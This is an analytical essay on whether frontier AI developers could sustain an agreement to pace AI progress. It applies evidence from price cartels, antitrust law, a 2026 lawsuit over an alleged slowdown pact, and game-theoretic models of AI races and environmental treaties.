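When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of its freelance projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. On the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, the best models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026 and 79 per cent eight months later. If the members of an agreement had reviewed its limits once a year, they could have missed most of either rise.

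AI is now responsible for part of this speed. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

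If other developers have sped up as much, a developer that breaches an agreement now gains about twice as much progress for each month the breach stays hidden. Six months of secret training would yield about as much progress as a year did before, and a seven-month lead would equal about 14 months of progress at the earlier pace.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, about 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users.

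The tasks that AI can't do limit how much it speeds up the whole. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

If *s* were 46 per cent, the factor would be 1.85. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over, so AI's share of all research is probably lower. The shortage of computing power for experiments may limit the speed-up further, but AI is also getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that on eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by human experts.

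### What is a small lead worth?

The same formula explains why a small advantage may become more valuable as AI takes over research. A developer whose AI does 46 per cent of the work moves about 19 per cent faster than a rival at 36 per cent. At 90 per cent, it moves twice as fast as a rival at 80 per cent. The gap is ten percentage points in both cases, but in the second it halves the share of work left for people, from 20 per cent to 10.

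A developer that is three months ahead of its rival and moves 19 per cent faster would extend its lead to a little over five months within a year, or to 15 months if it moved twice as fast. Both figures assume the rival learns nothing from the leader.

This also changes the incentive constraint. In a price cartel, the value of a breakthrough cancels out of the constraint, because cutting prices doesn't make a firm more likely to invent something. But a firm cheats on a pacing agreement by doing more research than the others, which raises its chance of a breakthrough.

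Let *q* be the chance that a year of cheating gives a developer a decisive lead, and let the lead last *m* more years. Assume that the cheat takes the whole joint profit during the year of the breach and for as long as it keeps the lead, and earns nothing otherwise. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if

(Π/*n*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ Π + *dq* × Π(1 − *d*^*m*) / (1 − *d*)

The table gives the highest *q* at which developers with a *d* of 0.9 would still keep the agreement.

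| How long the lead lasts after the year of the breach | Three developers | Five developers | Eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Any chance | Any chance | 28 per cent |
| 2 years | Any chance | 58 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 5 years | 63 per cent | 27 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 10 years | 40 per cent | 17 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Permanent | 26 per cent | 11 per cent | 3 per cent |

If leads are short, three developers can keep an agreement even when cheating is certain to put one of them ahead. If a lead would be permanent, a chance of just over one in four is enough to break it. (These figures ignore any fear of what a race might lead to.)

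So far, leads have been short. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which had similar results in mathematics and programming. Anthropic told METR that the evidence it redacted could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes rivals would copy its methods if they could. In the example above, if copying recovered four months a year, the slower-growing lead would shrink from three months to about one, but the faster-growing lead would still reach 11 months.

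No developer has driven its main rivals out of the market in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, but this is limited evidence that a breakthrough won't let one do so. If the yearly chance of such a breakthrough had been 40 per cent, there would still have been a 13 per cent chance of four years without one. Those years also came mostly before AI did much of the research.

Copying will protect an agreement less well if the cheating firm keeps its best model private, because rivals then have nothing to copy while the firm uses the model to develop its successor. Short leads are therefore a better reason to expect an agreement on releases to last than to expect the same of an agreement on training.

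Expectations about the future could undermine an agreement sooner. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If every member expected the agreement to collapse when such a system arrived, each would have a reason to defect before the others, as in a cartel whose members know when growth will end. Doubt about the date weakens this incentive, because a member that leaves too early gives up years of cooperation.

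Frontier AI scores "unfavourable" on innovation. The historical support for this score is thin, consisting of a handful of Griffin's cartels, weak links between research spending and collusion, and one experiment. The DRAM cartel shows that rapid progress alone needn't break an agreement. But frontier AI is moving very fast, and cheating on a pacing agreement, unlike cheating on a price cartel, gives a developer a better chance of pulling ahead. An agreement could reduce that advantage by limiting how developers use their best models for internal AI research, as well as which models they train or sell.

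## Can good organisation or legal permission make up for bad conditions?

Market conditions may only partly explain why some cartels last. In the study of 81 convicted cartels, neither the number of members nor industry concentration had a measurable effect on the risk of collapse. Levenstein and Suslow found that the way members organised themselves had much larger effects, and concluded that cartels last when they find ways to share reliable information and make up for imbalances between members. If that is right, AI developers could offset some of their unfavourable conditions by designing a good agreement.

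### Four practices

The table shows how four practices were associated with the two ways a cartel can end. A hazard ratio below 1 means that cartels with the practice were less likely to end in that way in a given year. (The 95 per cent intervals, in brackets, are calculated from the published test statistics.)

| Practice | Share of cartels | Natural death | Death by antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|
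| Compensating members that sell less than their quota | 33 per cent | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.61) | Not reported |
| Using a trade association to help run the cartel | 31 per cent | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.80) | 2.52 (1.3 to 5.0) |
| Assigning shares, territories or customers | 80 per cent | 0.59 (0.20 to 1.7) | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.50) |
| Retaliating against a member | 19 per cent | 4.11 (1.2 to 14) | 0.39 (0.16 to 0.96) |

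Taken at face value, the estimate for compensation means that if a cartel without it has a 6 per cent risk of natural death each year, one with it has a risk of less than 1 per cent. Over ten years, 54 per cent of cartels without compensation would survive that risk, compared with 92 per cent of those with it. The intervals are wide, but the estimates for compensation and trade associations barely changed across ten versions of the analysis. The estimate for retaliation was less stable, and in the version that controlled for concentration it fell to 2.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

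Monitoring had no significant effect, although four in five cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that the few cartels without monitoring were in markets where members could already see what they needed to know. Some of the cartels that did monitor used elaborate methods. Makers of pre-insulated pipes had their auditors certify each company's sales and then exchanged the certificates. Cartonboard makers sent regular reports to Fides, a Zurich trust company, which added up the figures and returned only the totals, so that members could follow the market without revealing their own figures to one another.

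### How the vitamin A producers settled up

The vitamin A cartel gave each member a quota. A member that got ahead of its quota during the year had to slow its sales so the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the members that had fallen short.

Suppose the vitamin sells for 30 dollars a kilo and costs 20 dollars to make. A member that sells 100 tonnes more than its quota earns an extra million dollars. It must then buy 100 tonnes from the others. If it pays the cartel's price, it spends 3 million dollars and saves the 2 million it would have spent making them, so it loses the whole extra million. If it pays only 25 dollars a kilo, it keeps half of the extra million.

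The members only had to count kilos. They didn't have to agree on how much profit anyone had lost, or whether the member that was ahead had cheated or just been lucky with its customers. This matters because false alarms make agreements harder to keep. With five firms, a *d* of 0.85 and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each period, the agreement fails, because 0.85 × 0.9 is 0.765 and the product must be at least 0.8. If compensation settled most of these cases peacefully and cut the chance to 2 per cent, the product would be 0.83 and the agreement would hold.

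Such a rule covers only the sales that members report or that others can discover, and it works only if the member that is ahead pays willingly. It also does nothing about sales lost to outsiders, which ended the vitamin B6 cartel.

### Why retaliation is a bad sign

Nearly all of the 81 cartels could threaten to retaliate, but fewer than one in five are known to have done it. Those that did collapsed four times as often as the rest. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of punishment holds a cartel together, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

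Levenstein and Suslow add that cartels often tolerated a little cheating, and that when they did retaliate, members were often disputing the terms of the agreement. Mitsubishi, for example, cut off supplies to companies that refused to sell its thermal fax paper at the recommended prices. Punishment can make cheating less profitable, but it doesn't settle a disagreement over whether a member's quota is fair.

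Retaliation also made it less likely that authorities would end the cartel, because a price war looks like competition and customers paying lower prices have less to complain about.

### Do good rules make cartels last?

Members choose their own rules, so a cartel could have good rules because it was already likely to last. Firms that trust one another, in a market that suits collusion, will find it easier to agree on compensation, and their cartel would probably have lasted longer than others even without it. Levenstein and Suslow accept that their result for compensation partly reflects this kind of trust.

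They also counted a practice as in use throughout a cartel's life even if members adopted it late. This is a problem because longer-lasting cartels have more years in which to adopt a rule. Suppose every cartel has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, and 10 per cent of those without a compensation rule adopt one each year. Even if the rule has no effect, the cartels that ever adopt it will last about 14 years on average and the others about five. The bias is small if most cartels agreed on compensation at the start, but we can't tell from the study how many did.

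The same bias should have made retaliation look helpful, since a long-lived cartel also has more occasions to retaliate. Retaliation looked harmful anyway, which makes it a more convincing warning sign. But a cartel may well retaliate because it is already collapsing.

Efforts to exclude outsiders show how hard it can be to separate a cartel's practices from its market conditions. Levenstein and Suslow write that cartels that made such efforts were somewhat less likely to break up, but the hazard ratio in their table is 2.24, which means they were more likely to break up. In one version the ratio is 2.98 and statistically significant. These results make sense if cartels mostly attack outsiders who are already a danger, but in that case they are little evidence of whether the attacks work.

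Better evidence on how cartels choose their rules comes from Finland, where cartels were legal and left written contracts. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studied 898 of these contracts and found that an industry's characteristics predict which type of cartel it will have. For example, quota cartels were more common in manufacturing and where buyers were mainly other companies. Quota cartels' contracts also contained more clauses, including some on how to govern the cartel.

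*Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, an earlier version of the study by Steen, Toivanen and Hyytinen, looked more closely at 109 manufacturing cartels and sorted their contract terms into 18 kinds of clause. A third of these were about raising profits. The rest dealt with instability by addressing members' incentives, the cartel's internal organisation or threats from outside. The three economists report on VoxEU, a website for economic research, that 52 per cent of the contracts had at least one clause related to the incentive constraint, the requirement that members find it worthwhile to keep the agreement. Nearly half of the cartels wrote down nothing about this, although they could have done so openly.

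The Finnish contracts are evidence that organisation follows at least partly from market conditions. Organisation may still have an effect of its own, since firms would hardly negotiate governance clauses they thought were useless. A clean test would compare similar industries whose cartels got different rules for reasons unrelated to the cartels' stability, but neither the Finnish studies nor the study of convicted cartels does that. Compensation probably helps, but by much less than the ratio of 0.14 implies.

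### Practice, and what it can't fix

Cartel members may also get better at cooperating. Levenstein and Suslow found in their survey that cartels with flexible organisations were more likely to survive changes in the market. Successful cartels often developed a hierarchy in which executives set policy and lower-level managers handled the frequent monitoring and negotiation. Firms seldom get such an arrangement right on the first attempt.

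In Eckbo's list of six aluminium cartels, each one after the second lasted at least as long as the one before. This is consistent with learning, but with so few cartels it could be chance. The Kanawha salt makers had far more practice but never made an agreement last. This may be because practice helps members agree with each other, while the salt makers' trouble was with producers outside the valley.

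Failed attempts to cooperate would harm AI developers more than they harm a price cartel. Developers could therefore practise on low-stakes agreements, such as shared rules for reporting incidents, before relying on one another to hold back a training run.

### What the law takes away

Firms in an illegal cartel can't take a cheat to court, and they also risk penalties. Levenstein and Suslow add those penalties to the incentive constraint in their American study. Let *θ* be the probability that authorities detect the cartel, *F* the penalty for a member they catch, and *L* the smaller penalty for a member that defects and reports the cartel. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if

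(Π/*n*) / (1 − *d*) − *θF* ≥ Π − *L*

Suppose five firms jointly earn 100 million dollars a year and *d* is 0.85. Keeping the agreement is worth 133 million to each firm before penalties. If *F* is 200 million and *θ* is 15 per cent, the expected penalty is 30 million, which leaves 103 million. A defector takes the full 100 million but still owes 20 million in penalties, which leaves 80 million, so the cartel holds. If authorities then cancel all penalties for a member that reports, and the resulting tips raise *θ* to 20 per cent, keeping the agreement is worth 93 million and defecting is worth 100 million, so the cartel fails even though its market has not changed.

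Levenstein and Suslow also cite Spagnolo, who showed that leniency can make collusion easier if it reduces penalties without cancelling them. One reason is that members can hold one another to the agreement by threatening to report it.

The evidence on leniency depends on the sample. Among convicted international cartels, the risk of natural death roughly quadrupled after 1995. In the American study, the risk of breakup was only 1.08 times as high after the Justice Department strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.50. That estimate comes from the November 2015 working paper. Levenstein and Suslow also reported that the policy had no significant effect on breakup in the abstract of the version they published in 2016.

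Both results can be right. The American data don't separate cartels that collapsed on their own from those that prosecutors broke up, and after 1993 prosecutors turned from small local cartels to large international ones. The strength of the policy may therefore show up only in the large international cartels.

The American study also found weak signs that leniency deterred new cartels. In one version of the analysis, about 18 per cent fewer formed in each sector per year (*p* = 0.10). Part of that drop may not be real, because the data stop in 2013 and some cartels that formed in the later years had probably not yet been caught.

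### What permission gives back

A trade association is worth much more to a legal cartel than to an illegal one. Suppose a cartel without an association has a 6 per cent yearly risk of natural death and the same risk of death by antitrust. Under the hazard ratios in the table, having an association would lower the first risk to 1.3 per cent and raise the second to 15.1 per cent.

| | Survives five years without an association | Survives five years with one |
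|---|---|---|
| Illegal cartel | 53 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Legal cartel | 73 per cent | 94 per cent |

An association gives members a place to talk and someone to mediate, but it also keeps records that prosecutors can use. This risk seems to have deterred American associations. The Justice Department often prosecuted them directly in the 1960s and 1970s, but none of the associations that helped run the 81 international cartels was American.

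Secrecy also makes it more awkward to compensate members that have sold too little. The old bromine cartel paid them cash. Modern cartels avoid such payments because they leave a paper trail, which is one reason the vitamin producers bought from one another instead. Legal cartels could also sell through a joint agency, which made secret discounts nearly impossible, but no cartel in the modern sample risked using one.

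Legal cartels often failed, and half of the American export cartels had ended within about five years. Legal permission lets members write down their terms and check one another openly, but it doesn't keep outsiders away or make a quota seem fair. It also doesn't necessarily let members enforce their terms in court. British cartels, for example, were lawful but couldn't do so.

An enforceable contract would help more. Five firms with a *d* of 0.75 can't sustain an agreement on their own, because keeping it is worth 80 million dollars to each firm and defecting is worth 100 million. If a court is certain to make a defector pay 20 million in damages, the gain from defecting disappears. If a breach has only a 50% chance of leading to a judgment, the damages have to be 40 million.

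### Compensating a developer that falls behind

A pacing agreement will sometimes hurt one member more than the others. A developer might postpone a nearly finished model while its rivals are still months from finishing theirs, or fail a safety test that they pass. Without compensation, it has to accept the loss or break the agreement.

The simplest remedy is for the large developers to pay the small one. If three developers have shares of 45, 45 and 10 per cent and a *d* of 0.85, each needs at least 15 per cent of the joint profit to prefer the agreement over taking the whole market. Each large developer could give the small one 2.5 per cent of the joint profit. The payments would have to continue for as long as the agreement did, because the small developer would have no reason to stay after a single payment in advance.

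Computing power may be a better form of compensation. A developer that trained beyond its allowance could give computing time to the others, just as a vitamin producer that had sold too much bought from those that had sold too little. It could also wait longer before its next training run, which would be closer to the first part of the vitamin A rule. If a developer failed its safety tests, those that had passed could share their methods with it, which would help it return sooner without speeding up anyone else.

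None of these remedies fully undoes a lead. Vitamin A is the same whoever sells it, so members of the vitamin A cartel could settle their accounts exactly at the end of the year. But a developer that discovers a better training method by accident can't give the discovery back, and if it shares the method to restore the balance, the whole frontier moves forward. Compensation would therefore work better for lost revenue than for lost position, and developers may care most about position.

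The industry currently has no body that could run such a scheme. Its nearest equivalent to a trade association is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to promote safety research and share good practice. American law generally allows an association to publish voluntary standards and circulate safety information, but competitors can't safely use one to agree on how fast to improve their products, let alone to pay one another to hold back.

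Frontier AI scores "unfavourable" on organisation for now, though this is easier to change than the number of developers or the pace of innovation. The outside evaluators that Amodei has proposed could serve the same purpose as the pipe makers' auditors. If the evaluators reported only whether each developer was within its limit, much as Fides reported only totals, developers could check one another without revealing their methods.

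### The lawsuit and the waiver

Even talking about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the main American law against cartels (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and triple damages.

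The complaint relies on what executives said in public and contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses. It doesn't claim that their worries about safety are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They say that slowing down together reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

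The plaintiffs hope to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Levine (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not certified a class as of 3 October, so subscribers had nothing to claim. The court had also not decided whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

Amodei had written that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety, and that the government could enable those conversations without taking part. As Stan explains, the complaint uses this request against Anthropic, citing it as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and citing their decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. A developer that asks for permission first may therefore be worse off in court than one that never asks, which could discourage developers from making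 such agreements openly.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A moat is a barrier that protects a business from competitors. The administration's suspicion is reasonable, since a legally protected slowdown could preserve the leaders' position, especially if newcomers could not afford its safety requirements.

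The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, makes a different argument, that profit-seeking companies shouldn't control AI safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs also claim that competition encourages responsible behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' own account, in which competition stops each of them from slowing down alone. But Rowley's argument would still apply to a waiver that let the companies set their own limits with nobody else present.

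In Fonseca and Normann's laboratory experiment, groups that had been allowed to talk kept colluding after they could no longer do so. Developers that met to discuss training limits could likewise reach an understanding about prices, even if the waiver didn't cover prices and nobody mentioned them. Government observers and published minutes would reduce this risk but make the discussions somewhat less frank.

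Short of a waiver, regulators could publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. That could make it safer to share test results or adopt a common measure of capability. But the guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, who could still sue.

Frontier AI scores "unclear" on legal permission because the developers don't have it and legal cartels have a mixed record. Much would depend on what a waiver covered. A waiver limited to conversations about safety would protect the talks but not necessarily any limits agreed in them, and it would probably exclude payments between developers. Those payments are the closest equivalent to the practice most strongly associated with survival among the 81 cartels, but they are also the part a court would find hardest to tell apart from an ordinary cartel.

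## Does evidence on price cartels carry over to safety agreements?

A price cartel makes its members money as soon as they raise their prices, at their customers' expense. A pacing agreement costs its members revenue because they delay selling better models. In return they get a lower chance of disaster, which never appears in a company's accounts. Cartel members can tell from the price whether their agreement is working, but developers that hold back for two years without a disaster can't tell whether their restraint prevented one or the danger was small all along.

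Price cartels and safety agreements both help outsiders. A firm outside a price cartel sells at the raised price, while a developer outside a pacing agreement benefits from the lower danger without giving anything up and can also win the members' customers. The temptation to let others hold back therefore carries over to safety agreements, but members of a safety agreement don't earn the extra profit that rewards cartel members for staying.

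Even the cartels that held back a technology mostly protected their members' profits. Light bulb makers sold more bulbs when each one burned out sooner, and car makers saved money on pollution controls. None of these cartels gave up profit to avoid a shared danger, so for agreements of that kind we have to rely on theory and environmental treaties.

### What a developer expects to lose

Take an invented developer that would gain *G* by defecting. Its defection raises the chance of a disaster by *p*, and in a disaster it would lose *L*. It complies if

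*pL* > *G*

Suppose *G* is 50 billion dollars and *L* is 800 billion, the company's entire value. If *p* is 1 per cent, defecting has an expected cost of 8 billion dollars, so the developer defects. If *p* is 10 per cent, the expected cost is 80 billion, so it complies. The break-even value of *p* is 6.25 per cent.

*p* is the amount by which this developer's own defection raises the chance of disaster, not the total chance. A developer might believe that a race among its rivals has a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that joining in would make it 32 per cent. Its *p* is only 2 per cent, so it defects despite its fear. A calmer developer that expects its rivals to comply, but thinks its own defection would raise the danger from 5 to 15 per cent, has a *p* of 10 per cent and keeps the agreement.

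Some AI leaders have said how dangerous they think AI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman has called the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. These are views about the total danger, so we can't infer anyone's *p* from them. Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is more relevant to *p*. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on what developers choose to do. A developer that believes this has a reason to hold back that a fatalist lacks, even if both think disaster is equally likely.

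The developer in the example also counts only its own losses. If a disaster would cost the world 100 trillion dollars, about a year's output, society would want the developer to comply whenever *p* was above 0.05 per cent. If *p* was between 0.05 and 6.25 per cent, the developer would defect even though the world's expected loss was greater than the developer's gain.

### Would a rival's restraint be enough?

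Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual description of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. The forum post argues that this label is wrong if the danger is large enough. It models two rivals that each choose once whether to build a superintelligent AI. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

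The table applies this model to the figures above. The winner gains 50 billion dollars, the loser loses 50 billion, and a disaster costs each of them 800 billion. Each entry is one developer's expected gain or loss, in billions of dollars.

| Chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster | Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Hold back | 0 | −57.5 |
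| 1 per cent | Build | 41.5 | −8 |
| 10 per cent | Hold back | 0 | −125 |
| 10 per cent | Build | −35 | −80 |

At 1 per cent, building is better in both columns, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10 per cent, a developer does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game changes from one to the other at 5.9 per cent, slightly below the earlier break-even point, because the winner now also loses its prize in a disaster. Whenever disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at 10 per cent.

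In a stag hunt, each developer will hold back without being threatened if it is sure the others are holding back too, so inspection matters more than punishment.

In the last column, however, building is better at both levels of danger. If a rival builds, both developers face the same expected loss whatever the other one does ($8 billion or $80 billion, depending on the level of danger), so the loss does not affect the other's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this reasoning to conclude that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a competitor waits.

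The conclusion holds only if the danger is the same however many developers race. If each project can cause a disaster of its own, a developer reduces the danger by holding back even if its rival builds. The forum post's author notes in the comments that if this kind of danger is high enough, mutual restraint becomes the only stable outcome. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the technical question of whether a second dangerous project adds much to the risk from the first.

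### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

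Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains *se*/*μ* per unit of safety from the better chance of winning. It loses 1/*n*, because it would have won with that probability anyway and its victory is now more dangerous. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

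More surprisingly, the risk is higher if every team knows every other team's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. At full enmity, the risk is then 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. This result conflicts less than it seems to with the cartel evidence that members need to monitor one another, because the teams in this model race once and have no agreement to monitor. Inspectors would avoid much of the conflict by reporting only whether each developer was within its limit.

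*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race, even though succeeding has a negative expected value for them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the problem. In the model, three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, over the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Getting there early raises a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A disaster at any developer destroys all three.

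Under a common rule, the three developers would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.0025. A developer choosing alone would require a cut of 0.083, about 33 times as much. Most of that gap comes from competition for the prize, and the rest from each developer counting only a third of the danger it creates.

| Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
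|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47 per cent |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6 per cent |

If only one developer adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule achieves when everyone follows it. If an agreement required every developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, but did not limit speed, developers would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent.

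The 75 per cent danger is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger is 25 per cent instead, a developer choosing alone demands a cut about seven times as large as the common rule requires, rather than 33 times. The developer still demands the larger cut, but how much larger depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is.

### When rivals can respond

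In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down doesn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But the developers in the model never react to one another's behaviour over time, so it leaves out the mechanism that keeps a cartel together.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) restore that mechanism in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*.

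The main result is easiest to see when the risk is a constant *λ* per year. If both firms race, their profits grow at *α* − *β* and they bear the risk. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*) but they bear no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, a stream that starts at 1 is worth

racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is lower, a joint slowdown can't last. If *λ* is above a higher threshold, (1 − *g*)*α*, an all-out race can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two thresholds, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

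Suppose full speed adds 30 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and subtracts 25 from its rival's. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The two danger levels are then 2.5 and 15 per cent a year. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of full speed, both levels would halve, so pacing would be stable at lower levels of danger.

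Fudenberg and Koh also let firms develop models in secret for a fixed time before deploying them. In the same example, an agreement can survive a lag of about six months if the risk is 3 per cent a year, 2.6 years if it is 5 per cent, and almost nine years if it is 10 per cent. A firm that races in secret is exposed to the danger it creates, so an agreement can survive slower detection when the danger is greater.

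These results are more hopeful than Gan's, partly because there are only two firms, so each has a large effect on the danger. A lead also never lets one firm win the whole market, the possibility that drives most of the racing in Gan's model. However, the firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they counted any of society's losses.

### Why only three countries sign

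Environmental treaties resemble pacing agreements in that members give something up and everyone shares the benefit. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modeled how much such a treaty can achieve when no outside authority can enforce it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a worked version of the model.

*N* identical countries each choose how much pollution to prevent. If a country prevents *q* and all of them together prevent *Q*, its net benefit is

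*wQ* − *cq*²/2

A country acting only in its own interest prevents *w*/*c*. If *k* countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint benefit, each prevents *k* times as much. Countries may join or leave freely, and the treaty is stable when no member wants to leave and no other country wants to join.

If a member leaves, it cuts its own effort and the remaining members cut theirs. Total prevention falls by 2(*k* − 1)*w*/*c*, which costs the leaver 2(*k* − 1)*w*²/*c*. It saves (*k*² − 1)*w*²/(2*c*) in costs. Staying is at least as good if

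2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2

which simplifies to *k* ≤ 3. However many countries share the problem, no more than three will keep the treaty.

In the FAO's example of ten countries, a treaty with three members gives each member a net benefit of 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would get 5,600, so none joins. The treaty raises the total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would have brought 200,000.

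The number three depends on the formula used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, anywhere from no countries to all of them sign, though many sign only when cooperation adds little. Barrett reached a similar conclusion with a second model, in which countries interact repeatedly and can use only punishments they wouldn't prefer to call off. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. One country's defection harms each of the others only slightly, so they have no reason to carry out a punishment severe enough to deter it.

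This makes the small number of frontier AI developers look more helpful than it did in the cartel data. If only the three leaders mattered, all three would sign. With eight identical developers, a three-member agreement would achieve only about 18 per cent of the possible gain.

AI developers aren't identical, though. If most of the danger comes from the most advanced models, the leaders can remove much of it themselves, whereas three average polluters can't remove much pollution. But outsiders in AI don't only benefit from the agreement, as outsiders to Barrett's treaty benefit from cleaner air; they also catch up with the leaders and can eventually become the source of the danger.

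### Openness, liability and state backing

A safety agreement has several advantages over a secret cartel. Its members can publish the terms, let inspectors in and compensate one another openly, if the law allows it. A cartel's customers want it to fail, whereas the public has a reason to want a safety agreement to succeed. A company that broke a published promise might lose staff as well as customers. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international effort to pace AI development, according to Axios.

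Openness creates legal risk. Huamani reports that the subscribers suing four AI companies cite a July statement by employees as evidence that the coordination began months before Amodei's essay.

Liability could bring a developer's losses closer to society's. Suppose breaking a safety agreement would earn a developer 50 billion dollars but raise the chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. The accident would cost the developer 100 billion dollars in lost business and cost other people 600 billion. Without liability, the developer's expected loss from defecting is 10 billion dollars, so it would defect. If courts made it pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be 70 billion, and it would comply. Liability does much less to deter the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

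A government can also punish a breach before any disaster happens, by fining a developer or cutting off its chip supply. That removes the central weakness in Barrett's model, but only within its own country.

### Punishments that hurt everyone

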